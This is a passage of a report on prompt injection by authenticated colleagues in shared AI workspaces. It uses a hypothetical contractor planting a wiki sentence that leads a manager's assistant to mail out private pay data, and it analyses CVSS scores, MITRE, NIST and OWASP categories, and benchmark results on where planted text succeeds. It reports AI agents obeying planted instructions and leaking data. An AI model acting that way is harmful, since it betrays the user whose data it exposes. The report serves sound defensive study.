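# Authenticated colleagues as attackers in shared AI workspaces

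## How one worker's text reaches another worker's AI assistant

Many organisations now run AI assistants that can read their internal documents. An assistant here is a language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) connected to workplace content and often to tools such as mail, file editing or search. People usually call it an agent when it carries out several steps by itself. A shared workspace is the set of documents, chat channels, wikis, tickets and folders that several people can write to and an assistant can read. Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack AI both work on this kind of material.

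Anyone who can write in the workspace can plant instructions there that someone else's assistant may read and follow, which security researchers call prompt injection. They tend to picture the writer as an anonymous outsider with no account in the workspace, whose text gets in through a web page or an incoming email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), for example, attributes planted text to an external attacker. The insider on its list of adversaries is someone who grants overly broad credentials.

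The writer can also be an authenticated colleague, a person whose account the organisation has verified and who is allowed to write content that other people's assistants read. Colleagues log in, and the company knows their names and records what they do, so they may be easier to catch and less inclined to attempt an attack. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what happens between a colleague writing a sentence and someone else's assistant acting on it.

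Suppose a company employs a contractor, Mara, who is allowed to edit its internal wiki. Tom, a finance manager there, has an AI assistant that can search the wiki and his private files and send mail from his account. One of those files lists what the company pays each contractor. Mara's contract is coming up for renewal, and she wants to see the list but isn't allowed to open it. She edits the wiki page on contractor invoices, adding one sentence meant for any assistant that reads the page.

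### From a question to an answer

A week later Tom asks his assistant which contractor invoices he needs to approve and what the rules are. The language model behind the assistant has no direct access to Tom's files or the company's wiki, so other software has to fetch the relevant material. According to Microsoft, when a user types a prompt, Copilot searches the emails, chats and documents the user can open and adds related content to the prompt, a step Microsoft calls grounding. Copilot then sends the expanded prompt to the model and returns the response to the user.

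Slack uses the same technique, called retrieval-augmented generation. To summarise a channel, it sends the model the messages and the instructions for summarising them in a single prompt. The model retains none of this, so each request needs a new set of passages. Slack reasonably counts this as a privacy benefit, but everyone whose messages are included has written part of the prompt.

In Tom's case, the search finds the wiki page on invoices and his own list of contractor rates, and the software copies passages from both into the model's working text, next to his question. Mara's sentence gets there because it is on a page that matched his question, even though she has not touched his account or his assistant. The attack works only if a colleague's search retrieves the page, which isn't hard to arrange for someone who knows what her colleagues ask about.

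An assistant with tools can do more than answer questions. As Surapani and colleagues describe it, the surrounding software gives the model a list of the tools it may use, the model produces a structured request for one of them, and the software executes the request. The software then adds the result to the working text, where it can influence the next step. Search results, opened files and received emails all enter this way, and each may contain text by a different author.

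### Why the model cannot reliably separate reading matter from instructions

In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a web form and the database behind the form executes it. Programmers stopped this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this fix does not carry over to language models. A model receives instructions and data as one run of text, with no division between them, and predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it, the request and the hidden instruction reach the model in the same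 text.

Developers wrap each part of the text in tags that give it a role, such as user, assistant or tool output, and train the model to follow the user and treat tool output only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model's internal representation of the text matches these tags. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the role tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. When they applied it to text that sounded like a user but carried the tool-output tag, it still classified the text mostly as user text, with average scores of about 88% user and 9% tool in one model.

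The same measurement predicted whether attacks worked. Across 1,000 attempts to make an assistant leak data, the attack success rate (the share of test runs in which the assistant carries out the attacker's goal) rose from 2% where measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. So the label on a retrieved passage gives some protection, but less when the passage is phrased like a user's request.

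The labels also provide no separate role for Mara. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, points out that assistants were designed around a single person. The standard chat format has one "user" role for all human input. Depending on the product, Mara's sentence appears either in the same prompt as Tom's question or under the tag for tool output. Neither position identifies her as a second person with rights of her own.

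Newer models resist prompt injection much better than the ones Ye and colleagues studied. No attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results on every prompt injection evaluation it covers, but Anthropic adds that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

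These are large improvements, and a planted sentence can no longer be assumed to work. I would still not rely on the zero success rate, because the browser tests use hostile web pages, and a colleague's wiki page about a routine procedure is a different kind of text. Surapani and colleagues add that a success rate of a few percent may be tolerable when the damage is a bad paragraph, but not when it is irreversible, because the attacker can try again.

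### Whose permissions the assistant uses

Tom's assistant can open the list of contractor rates because Tom can. Under delegated permission, the assistant acts with the rights of the person who asks. Copilot "can only reference work content you're already authorized to access", according to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?*. Slack fetches messages using the access list of the person making the request. For outside services such as Google Drive and GitHub, Slack's *How we built enterprise search to be secure and private* describes a login protocol, OAuth, through which each user grants Slack specific rights. Slack requests only read access to these services, and its search can do no more than the user could.

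Without delegated permission, any employee could ask the assistant for everyone's salary. But each check concerns only the person asking. The software checks that Tom may read the wiki page, open the rates and send mail. It never checks whether Mara, who wrote the sentence that prompted the last two steps, has the right to take them.

If the model follows her sentence, it opens the list, copies the rates into a message and sends it from Tom's account to a project mailbox that Mara can read. Tom also gets a correct answer about his invoices. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, reported a similar flaw, in which text in a public channel could be used to extract a secret from a private one.

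The harm depends mostly on whose assistant reads the page. Surapani and colleagues argue that severity grows with the authority available at the moment of compromise, regardless of how sophisticated the planted text is. Mara's sentence would do almost no harm if the assistant reading it belonged to an intern with no valuable private files. In *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft*, Schneier uses Simon Willison's list of the ingredients for data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. Tom's assistant has all three, and Mara doesn't need the data to leave the company because she has a mailbox inside it.

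In July 2026, the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy showed in En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* that hidden instructions in Word documents can spread between colleagues' files through Copilot. In his scenario, an employee downloads a market analysis from a compromised website and gives it to Copilot as a source for a financial report. Copilot alters figures in the report and copies the hidden instructions into it. When the employee shares the report and a colleague uses it as a source for another one, Copilot does the same to the new report without the original file.

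The instructions were in white text. *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Word strips colour and font size before passing a document to the model, so Copilot could read what a human reader would miss. Microsoft deployed two mitigations, one of them an upgrade to the model GPT-5.5. Måløy reproduced the attack on GPT-5.6 a day after that upgrade, and it still worked at publication. Unlike Mara, the colleague in this researcher's demonstration passes the text on unknowingly, but the route from one worker's file to another worker's assistant is the same.

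### The confused deputy

Security engineers encountered a similar problem long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The operators let it write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the billing information was lost.

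Hardy argued that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program with more rights than the person who misuses it. Hardy proposed replacing general permissions with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant access to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output, so it could not mix them up.

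Tom's assistant fits the description only if one is careful about who the misuser is. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a narrow definition. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a person or program and a resource. A confused deputy attack then requires that

(user, resource) ∉ R, while (agent, resource) ∈ R.

An employee who may not open the personnel database asks an agent for all salaries, and the agent, which has access, supplies them. Delegated permission prevents this by giving the agent no more access than its user. With Tom as the user, both pairs are in R, so the case does not meet the definition. The pair missing from R is (Mara, contractor rates), but Mara made no request for the software to check. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) covers her case with a wider definition, in which an attacker uses injected content to manipulate an agent into using its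 legitimate authority for the attacker's goal.

Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to a language model. The compiler's programmers knew which line of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could give each the right authority. A language model uses Tom's question and Mara's sentence together to produce its next step, so developers have no separate lines of code to give different authority. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to use ordinary, predictable software outside the model to limit what it can do.

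David C recommends a rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. This would prevent the theft, but the assistant could no longer open Tom's private files after reading Mara's page, and his question needs both. Surapani and colleagues propose a milder rule, under which an agent that has read untrusted content must get fresh authorisation before it writes or sends anything. Tom would get his answer, and the odd message to the project mailbox would wait for his approval. That helps as long as he reads what he is approving and the software counts a colleague's wiki page as untrusted.

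### Four terms for what the company checks and records

Authentication means checking that whoever uses an account is entitled to it. Mara and Tom both logged in properly, and nobody stole a password.

Authorisation is the set of rules on what an account may read, write or do. Mara may edit the wiki page, and Tom may open the rates and send mail, so the system refuses none of the requests in this episode.

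An audit trail records which account did what, to which item, and when. Here it might include Mara's edit to a wiki page and a message that Tom's account sent a week later.

Attribution means establishing which text caused a harmful act and who is responsible for that text. In Mara's case, someone would have to connect the message to the wiki edit, and nothing in an ordinary mail log would prompt them to check the wiki. Surapani and colleagues use "attribution gap" for authenticated actions that nobody can trace to a task a human authorised, and they consider these more dangerous than unauthenticated actions because everything about them looks legitimate. Chen and colleagues describe a related difficulty, in which one action may combine the user's request, another person's message, stored memory and several tool calls, so the people affected cannot tell which of them produced the result.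 In Måløy's scenario, even a perfect link from the altered report back to its source document would lead to an employee who did not know what the file contained.

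## The authenticated colleague as a distinct attacker

Mara used an account the company had given her, on a page she had every right to edit, to get a list she had no right to see. Each of those facts supplies one part of the definition. An authenticated colleague becomes an attacker when that person

1. holds an account that the organisation has verified,
2. has a legitimate right to write material that other people's assistants read, and
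3. writes there to bring about an effect that the writer's own rights do not allow.

Most employees have an account and the right to edit the wiki from their first day. An attacker differs from the wiki's other editors only in intent, which no software records.

An "effect" can be more than reading a forbidden file. Suppose Mara is allowed to delete a shared folder but gets Tom's assistant to do it so that the log shows Tom's name. She still meets the definition because her rights don't include acting as Tom. False information can count too. If she writes on the wiki that a supplier has changed its bank account, she hasn't instructed anyone's assistant. But an assistant that prepares payments may use the new number, and Mara has no right to redirect payments. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, also groups misleading content with planted instructions in its *AI Agent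 Tool Data Poisoning*.

Some studies already test an attacker of this kind. In *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026), an insider can write to shared folders but needs the victim's agent to get at protected information. Researchers more often define attackers by access alone. The "workspace adversary" in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) is anyone who can write or rename files in a code repository that a developer later opens. That could be the project's maintainer, a contributor who proposes a change, or someone who has compromised outside software that the project depends on. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts attacks on an assistant's stored notes by whether the attacker can write to the store, only send queries, or only influence a web page the agent visits.

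Defining an attacker only by access makes sense for testing a model, because the model receives the same sentence whoever typed it. The accountability argument, however, depends on the attacker being a person with a name, an employer and a job to lose, so it cannot be made about an attacker defined this way.

### People who resemble the authenticated colleague

| Writer | Verified account | Right to write what others' assistants read | Aims beyond own rights |
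|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague who attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymous outside author | No | No | Yes |
| User who misuses their own assistant | Yes | Makes no use of it | Yes |
| Administrator | Yes | Yes | Rarely, since the rights are already there |
| Intruder with a stolen account | Yes, but it belongs to someone else | No | Yes |
| Careless colleague | Yes | Yes | No |

An anonymous outside author can sometimes be identified. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button opens a web address that passes the instructions to the user's assistant. They are meant to make the assistant remember the company as a trusted source. The companies have no account with the victim, but the text names the company it promotes. An outsider with an obvious commercial motive can therefore be easier to identify than a colleague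 whose motive is hidden.

A user who misuses their own assistant leaves a simpler record. If Mara asked a personnel assistant to reveal salaries, her account, her question and the reply would all be in one conversation. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies this as a direct prompting attack, because the attacker is the system's primary user. Indirect prompt injection comes from a "third party" who controls a document or web page that the model will read, and it often harms the primary user. Mara is a third party to Tom's conversation, though she works in the same company.

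An administrator can usually open Tom's file or grant themselves access to it, so planting text for Tom's assistant gains them nothing. An administrator who wants the act to appear under Tom's name is the exception, and does meet the definition.

The intruder is the hardest to tell apart from Mara, because the workspace would record the same login, edit and sentence for both. An investigator who finds Mara's name beside a planted sentence therefore can't tell from the edit history alone whether she planted it or is the victim of an intruder who used her account.

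The careless colleague intends no harm. According to *Bad Memory* (2026), a user who copies an agent's configuration from an online forum into their workspace adopts every instruction in it, including any that a stranger wrote to cause harm. Apart from this case, the paper's threat model covers anyone who can control a file that an agent loads, and its results do not depend on how the text got there.

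### Cases at the edge of the definition

A consultant from another firm joins a shared chat channel. The host company has admitted her account, and her employer has checked her identity. If the host's assistants read the channel and she plants text in it to reach the host's private files, she meets all three conditions of the definition. The accountability argument fits her poorly, though, because the host cannot dismiss her and may have to ask her employer for help finding out what happened.

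Unlike a current colleague, a former employee whose account still works is an intruder. Their password is correct, but their right to use the account and edit the wiki ended with the job. The company knows who they are but can no longer threaten to fire them.

Customers who file support tickets through a login are harder to classify. They may legitimately write text that a support worker's assistant will read, but the company may have checked nothing beyond an email address. Vulnerability analysts face the same question when they decide whether an attack requires privileges. According to *Privileges Required*, by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, accounts that people can create for themselves generally don't count. By that reasoning, a customer with a self-made login belongs with the outside authors. But a bank customer whose passport the bank has checked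 can meet all three conditions, even though the bank doesn't employ them.

A recruiter uploads a CV in which a stranger has hidden an instruction to recommend the candidate. The recruiter has the account and the right to upload, but only the stranger intends to manipulate the AI, so neither meets the definition. This is an outsider's attack that came in through a careless colleague. If the recruiter knew about the hidden text and uploaded the file because of it, this would be an authenticated colleague's attack, although the upload record would look the same.

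Workers also let AI agents post from their accounts. Suppose Mara's agent posts a planted sentence under her name. If she told the agent to write it, she is the attacker. If the agent copied it from a page that someone else had prepared, the account name identifies the wrong person as the attacker. A misleading sentence may also appear without any attacker. Lin and colleagues note that a summariser with full permission to write can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact.

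The term "co-tenant" also needs care. Two companies that keep their wikis with the same cloud provider share its servers and software, but neither can write on the other's pages. One could reach the other's assistants only if the provider's separation between customers failed. Two departments on one wiki, or two firms in one chat channel, share the text itself, so an attack between them can succeed even when every separation works as designed.

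Lin and colleagues include write authorization and "principal-scoped retrieval" among five requirements for governing an agent's memory. Roughly, only permitted writers may add to the memory, and a search returns only what the person asking may see. A leak between two cloud customers violates at least the search rule. Mara violates neither rule, since the wiki let her edit the page and Tom's assistant retrieved only material Tom may read. In this report, the authenticated colleague is always someone who shares the workspace.

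### Where MITRE, NIST and OWASP put the role

Attackers were planting malicious content in shared folders long before anyone had an AI assistant. *Taint Shared Content* (2017), an entry in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of techniques for attacking computer networks, describes an adversary who adds a malicious program, script or exploit to a valid file on a network drive or in an internal code repository. The code runs when another user opens the file. Attackers use this for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine in a network to others. Mara's method has the same structure, but the planted content is a sentence instead of code, and an assistant opens the file instead of a user. MITRE lists office suites and online software services among the affected platforms.

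MITRE's twelve examples, however, are five hacking groups and seven pieces of malware, and none is an employee with a grievance. One of the groups, Gamaredon, injected malicious macros into every Word and Excel document on the drives it could reach.

The recommended defences are also poorly suited to stopping a colleague who writes plain text. Three of the four (antivirus software, control over which programs may run, and protection against exploits) target malicious code. The detection advice covers macros, scripts and unusual file types, none of which Mara's sentence contains. The fourth defence is to minimise the number of people with write access, and an older pattern from MITRE (2015) goes as far as disallowing shared content. Either would have stopped Mara, but a wiki that few people can edit loses most of its purpose.

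ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, comes closer to treating the authenticated colleague as a distinct attacker. Its *Thread* entry describes malicious instructions that stay active for the rest of a conversation. If an agent is active in a Slack channel, one user's message can change how it behaves towards the others. That user is in effect an authenticated colleague. But the entry's example of direct injection is an adversary who has acquired a user's access keys, and MITRE does not distinguish that adversary from a colleague. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, another ATLAS entry, describes content placed where an agent's tools will retrieve it, but does not specify who wrote it.

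ATLAS does use the word "insider", but for a hijacked assistant rather than a colleague. MITRE worked with the security company Zenity Labs to add a case study called "Financial Transaction Hijacking with M365 Copilot as an Insider". In it, a user asks Copilot for a supplier's bank details, and an attacker outside the company gets a fraudulent answer into the response. The attacker doesn't need a compromised account.

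NIST sorts attackers by what they control, and counts control of training data, queries, documents and the model itself as separate capabilities. A colleague and a stranger who can both alter a document therefore have the same capability. NIST comes close to the accountability argument when it suggests that checking users' identities, and restricting access for those who break the rules, may make monitoring more effective. But it suggests this for direct prompting, where the person to punish is the one typing the question. For indirect injection it proposes training, detection and filtering, and adds that many defences against direct attacks can be adapted. It doesn't explain how checking Tom's identity would help against text that Mara wrote.

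NIST has also been adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems. The catalogue covers accounts and audit records, so it would be a natural place to include the role. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and was collecting comments on an annotated outline in February 2026, ahead of a first public draft.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, lists prompt injection first in its 2026 Top 10 risks for applications built on language models, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, SC Media reports. None of the ten names refers to who the attacker is. The new edition widens prompt injection to include instructions that persist in memory, according to the security vendor Invicti (2026). For the first time, OWASP also analysed real incidents alongside its vote among practitioners.

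Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection kept first place in OWASP's ranking, although OWASP knows of relatively few recorded incidents. Categories like this one group attacks by colleagues with attacks by strangers, so counting incidents by category can't show which of the two attack more often. OWASP's separate list for agents, from December 2025, adds goal hijacking and rogue agents, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. These categories also describe what goes wrong with the agent rather than who caused it.

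### What a login does to the severity score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams widely use to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, gives a different score when an attack requires an account. FIRST, the US non-profit that owns CVSS, publishes the formula for version 3.1. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a good test of this difference because it involved an outsider's text. Researchers at Aim Security found that a specially worded email could make Copilot disclose data. Microsoft has fixed the flaw and told reporters that nobody had exploited it, according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*.

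The published entry, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), contains Microsoft's rating as a string of abbreviations, eight of which determine the score. The attack works over a network (AV:N), with low complexity (AC:L), and needs no privileges (PR:N) and no action by another user (UI:N). Its scope is "changed" (S:C), meaning that the harm reaches resources outside the control of the flawed component. The loss of confidentiality is high (C:H), the loss of integrity is low (I:L), and availability does not suffer (A:N). Each value has a fixed constant. The impact comes first:

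ISS = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.657

Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717

ISS is the impact sub-score, which combines the three kinds of loss. The ease of the attack is a product of the constants for network access, complexity, privileges and user interaction, in that order:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

With a changed scope, CVSS multiplies the sum by 1.08, which gives 9.29. It then rounds up to one decimal place to get the 9.3 in Microsoft's entry.

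If the same flaw required an ordinary employee's account, PR:N would become PR:L, and the privileges constant would fall from 0.85 to 0.68. Exploitability would drop to 3.110 and nothing else would change, so the score would be 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.110) = 8.45, which rounds up to 8.5. Requiring a login therefore lowers the score by 0.8 points and moves the flaw from "critical", which starts at 9.0, to "high".

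The same entry contains a second rating of EchoLeak, from the US National Vulnerability Database, which treats the scope as unchanged and records no loss of integrity. That rating is 7.5, and would be 6.5 if the attacker needed an account. It is 1.8 points below Microsoft's rating, a gap more than twice as large as the reduction in Microsoft's score if a login were required.

The discount reflects how hard it is to get into a position to attack. FIRST defines the privileges metric by the privileges an attacker must already have, and the score is highest when the attacker needs none. CVSS has no metric for the chance that someone identifies the attacker afterwards. The closest is an optional adjustment for the likelihood of attack, based on whether working exploit code is available. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

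Mara and the rest of the staff already have the account, so the barrier that lowers the score doesn't stop them. Because CERT/CC excludes how an attacker obtained the credentials from the metric, an attack by Mara would get the same score as one by an intruder using her stolen password, although the accountability argument has to treat Mara and the intruder differently.

### The accountability argument in six premises

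The case for worrying less about colleagues is plausible, and it is easier to test as a list of separate claims:

1. The workspace ties each edit to an account.
2. The account leads to one person.
3. Investigators can trace the harm to the edit.
4. Someone notices the harm.
5. The company can show that the person intended it.
6. The penalty the person expects outweighs the gain.

The claim that colleagues are easier to catch doesn't require weighing the penalty against the gain, but the claim that they are less likely to attack requires all six premises. Mara must also believe those premises, because she decides based on her own estimate.

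A login directly supports only the premises about accounts and people, and even that support is weaker in the hard cases. An intruder or an agent posting under Mara's name breaks the link between account and person, and a self-made customer account may never have had one. The former employee's account is still linked to a person, but the most obvious penalty no longer applies.

The other premises depend on what happens after the login. Tom got his answer, so he has no reason to complain, and nothing about the message sent from his account points to the wiki edit. If someone does connect the two, Mara can say that she was writing a note about procedure and didn't expect an assistant to act on it. The company could still take away her editing rights without proving intent, but dismissing her or taking her to court would be harder. An outsider's planted email raises the same problems of noticing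 the harm and tracing it to a text, but finding that text would not identify who wrote it.

The premises work as a chain, which makes the overall chance of a penalty lower than any single link suggests. Let p₁ to p₅ be the chances that the first five hold for a successful attack, each given that the others before it do. The chance that the company ends up punishing the attacker is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅,

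and the attack is a bad bargain when P × L > G, where L is what the attacker would lose and G is the gain. Suppose that the records are perfect, so that p₁ and p₂ are both 1, and that the remaining three chances are each one half. These numbers are only an illustration. P is then 12.5%, and the attacker's loss would have to be more than eight times the gain.

If nobody notices failed attempts, the chance that the planted text works does not affect this comparison. The attacker neither gains nor loses from a failure, so a more resistant model lowers the expected gain but does not stop the attack from being worthwhile. If the company also catches failed attempts, the chance of success matters, because the attacker risks the penalty even when there is no gain.

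## What a colleague can do that an outsider cannot

A colleague who risks more than an outsider may also gain more and need fewer attempts that someone might notice. Mara has four possible advantages over a stranger. She knows what Tom works on, she can choose where to put her sentence, she can collect the result without sending it out of the company, and people and their assistants may believe what she writes.

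The most detailed evidence comes from APEX-Harm, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues in which the attacker can write to the victim's shared folders. It can show how much some of these advantages help an insider, but not how far a colleague would outperform a stranger overall, because it has no anonymous outsider for comparison.

### An attacker who can write to the shared folders

The benchmark builds on 15 tasks, five each from investment banking, law and management consulting. In one, the agent must work out how much cash a company would hold if it spent only 80% of its planned investment. The agent works in a simulated company with 115 to 328 files per task, plus email, a calendar and chat. Word and PDF files average 43 pages, so each task includes far more material than the agent needs to read.

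Yang and colleagues turned these tasks into 180 attack cases and ran each once on 12 models. In some cases the attacker knows a few keywords from the victim's request. Like Mara, the attacker cannot see the full request, open protected files or use the victim's mail account.

Besides the attack success rate, the researchers measured an exposure rate, the share of runs in which the agent reads the planted instruction, even if it then ignores it. They determined success by checking the mailboxes, folders and web requests left by each run. Fixed rules decided 94% of these checks, and a language model judged the rest. A human annotator agreed with the model in all 20 success cases they reviewed and in 38 of 40 exposure cases.

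| Attack | Cases per model | Average exposure | Average success | Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a new file, message or calendar event | 30 | 89% | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| Note telling the agent to run the attacker's script | 30 | 88% | 29% | 3% | 0% |
| Instruction swapped in while the agent works | 30 | 62% | 17% | 3% | 0% |
| Script swapped in while the agent works | 15 | 49% | 20% | 13% | 0% |
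| The same, but the user lets the agent follow instructions in files | 15 | 58% | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| User asks for a task script that the attacker has replaced, and it acts at once | 15 | not measured | 84% | 13% | 100% |
| The same, but the script needs information from the agent | 15 | not measured | 81% | 27% | 80% |
| User asks for a general-purpose script from the attacker | 30 | not measured | 73% | 3% | 80% |
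| All cases | 180 | 73% | 41% | 8% | 28% |

The attacks succeed 41% of the time overall, with rates ranging from 8% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 58% for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. The overall rate is this high partly because in 60 of the 180 cases the user asks the agent to run a script that the attacker controls, and those attacks succeed far more often than the others. The average over the remaining 120 cases is about 23%, which is a better guide to how often a planted sentence like Mara's would succeed.

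An attack can succeed even when the model does the requested work well. Gemini 3.8 Flash did that work best, with an average score of 0.877 out of 1, but the attacker still succeeded in 33% of its cases.

Each case ran only once, so chance affects the figures by an unknown amount. The 180 cases reuse the same 15 tasks, and each model's result for one kind of attack comes from only 15 or 30 cases. Even if 30 independent runs produced no successes, the true success rate p could still be as high as 9.5%, where (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05. The models also ran at different settings. For example, Opus 5 used maximum reasoning effort and GPT-6 Astra used low effort. The table is therefore better evidence about kinds of attack than about which model is safest.

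### Knowing what other people work on

Mara knows that Tom approves contractor invoices, so she can put her sentence on a page he will need. Yang and colleagues tested an attacker with a modest version of this knowledge, three or four phrases from the victim's request that a co-worker might pick up in conversation, such as a client's name and the type of analysis. The attacker uses these phrases in the name and text of the planted file. For comparison, they ran the same attacks with generic names, such as one for a script that calculates a "final result".

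| Model | Success with keywords | Success without | Exposure with keywords | Exposure without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50% | 45% | 85% | 70% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 60% | 55% | 100% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75% | 60% | 95% | 80% |

Each percentage comes from 20 cases, so one case changes it by five points. With keywords, the attacker had one fewer success on DeepSeek, one more each on Terra and GLM, and three more on Gemini. Across the four models, the attacker succeeded in 42 of 80 cases with keywords and 38 without. Yang and colleagues conclude that keywords generally improve both the exposure and success rates. That is fair for exposure, which rose from 69 cases to 76, but a difference of four successes could easily be chance.

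The effect may be small because these agents found the file anyway. They had a few hundred files to look through, and an agent has reason to open a file said to contain the final result, whatever its task. A company wiki may have tens of thousands of pages, and a search engine gives the agent only a few passages that match the question. Knowing what Tom will ask probably matters more there, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

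The benchmark also gives the attacker a goal, so it can't measure how much it helps to know what to steal. A stranger would have to guess that the list of contractor rates exists and that Tom can open it, or plant a much vaguer instruction.

### Choosing where the text sits

An insider can edit a file that people already use or create a new one. Editing seems more useful to an attacker, since colleagues trust the existing file and their agents may already read it. Yang and colleagues also gave the editing attacker the complete request and a record of which files an agent had opened in an earlier run, while the attacker who created a file had only the keywords.

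The instruction worked much better in a new file than in an existing one. GPT-5.6 Terra read the new file in 85% of 20 cases and obeyed it in 50%. When the instruction was added to an existing file, Terra read it in 20% of cases if it was at the top and 45% if it was beside a passage on the same topic, but never obeyed it. Gemini 3.6 Flash obeyed the new file in 75% of cases and the edited files in 10%.

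Part of the reason is probably how agents read. In the runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 88% of direct tool calls executed code, which agents used to search files and pull out the parts they wanted. They can easily miss a sentence in a long document this way. But Terra's results suggest that missed instructions aren't the whole explanation. Terra never obeyed in the nine cases where it read the instruction beside the matching passage, but obeyed in ten of the 17 cases where it read the new file. The instruction may look like part of the job when it is in a short file entirely about the task.

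If this carries over to wikis, Mara would do better to create a page called something like "How to approve contractor invoices" than to edit the page everyone knows.

The choice of folder also affects whether an attack succeeds, at least in software projects. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* reports tests on gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's downloadable model. The researchers planted an instruction to run a script in a code repository, then asked the model to explain the repository. The attack succeeded in 38% of sessions when the instruction was two folders deep, 24% at three and 8.5% at four. The rate fell at three folders mainly because the agent opened fewer of the deeper files, and at four the agent was also less likely to follow the instruction.

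Position within a file had a similar effect. The agent obeyed a plain instruction at the beginning of the project's README file in 8% of the sessions in which it opened the file, compared with 2% when the instruction was at the end. These results come from one model, one request and ten repositories, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. An outsider can also choose a folder by proposing a change to a public project, but the maintainers have to accept it.

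Someone who can run a program on the shared drive can also change files while the agent works. In APEX-Harm's attacks of this kind, a background program watches which files the agent opens. After the agent reads one, the program hides the original and replaces it with a "corrupted" copy that directs the agent to the attacker's instruction or script. It later restores the original, so the altered copy is gone when anyone looks. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, removing the fake corruption cut exposure from 10 of 15 runs to 3, and successful attacks from 4 to 1. An engineer with an account on the file server might be able to do this, but an ordinary wiki editor couldn't.

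A colleague can also make a file less visible to people. Yang et al. gave some planted files names beginning with a dot, which many file managers hide. In ten cases per model, exposure fell slightly, but attack success stayed at 20% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 40% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

These advantages don't put colleagues far ahead of outsiders, who can still send emails. In a small comparison with Gemini 3.6 Flash, instructions in emails and calendar events each succeeded in three of five cases, and those in chat messages succeeded in four. No type of file succeeded in more than two of five. Five cases are too few to rank the routes, but nothing in these results suggests that email is a weak one. Colleagues can put instructions in more places, and their clearest advantage is over strangers who can only put text on a web page and hope that an assistant visits it.

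### Collecting the result inside the organisation

Mara can collect Tom's list in a mailbox inside the company, but an outsider has to get it out of the company. Yang and colleagues compared these two kinds of goal for three models. Some planted instructions told the agent to send information outside by email, chat or web link. Others told it to leave information in a shared folder or a calendar that the attacker could read.

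| Model | How the instruction arrived | Sent outside | Left inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Already in place | 1 of 14 | 15 of 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Swapped in during the work | 0 of 14 | 14 of 16 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Already in place | 9 of 14 | 16 of 16 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Swapped in during the work | 4 of 14 | 15 of 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Already in place | 3 of 14 | 12 of 16 |
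| GPT-5.6 Terra | Swapped in during the work | 0 of 14 | 7 of 16 |

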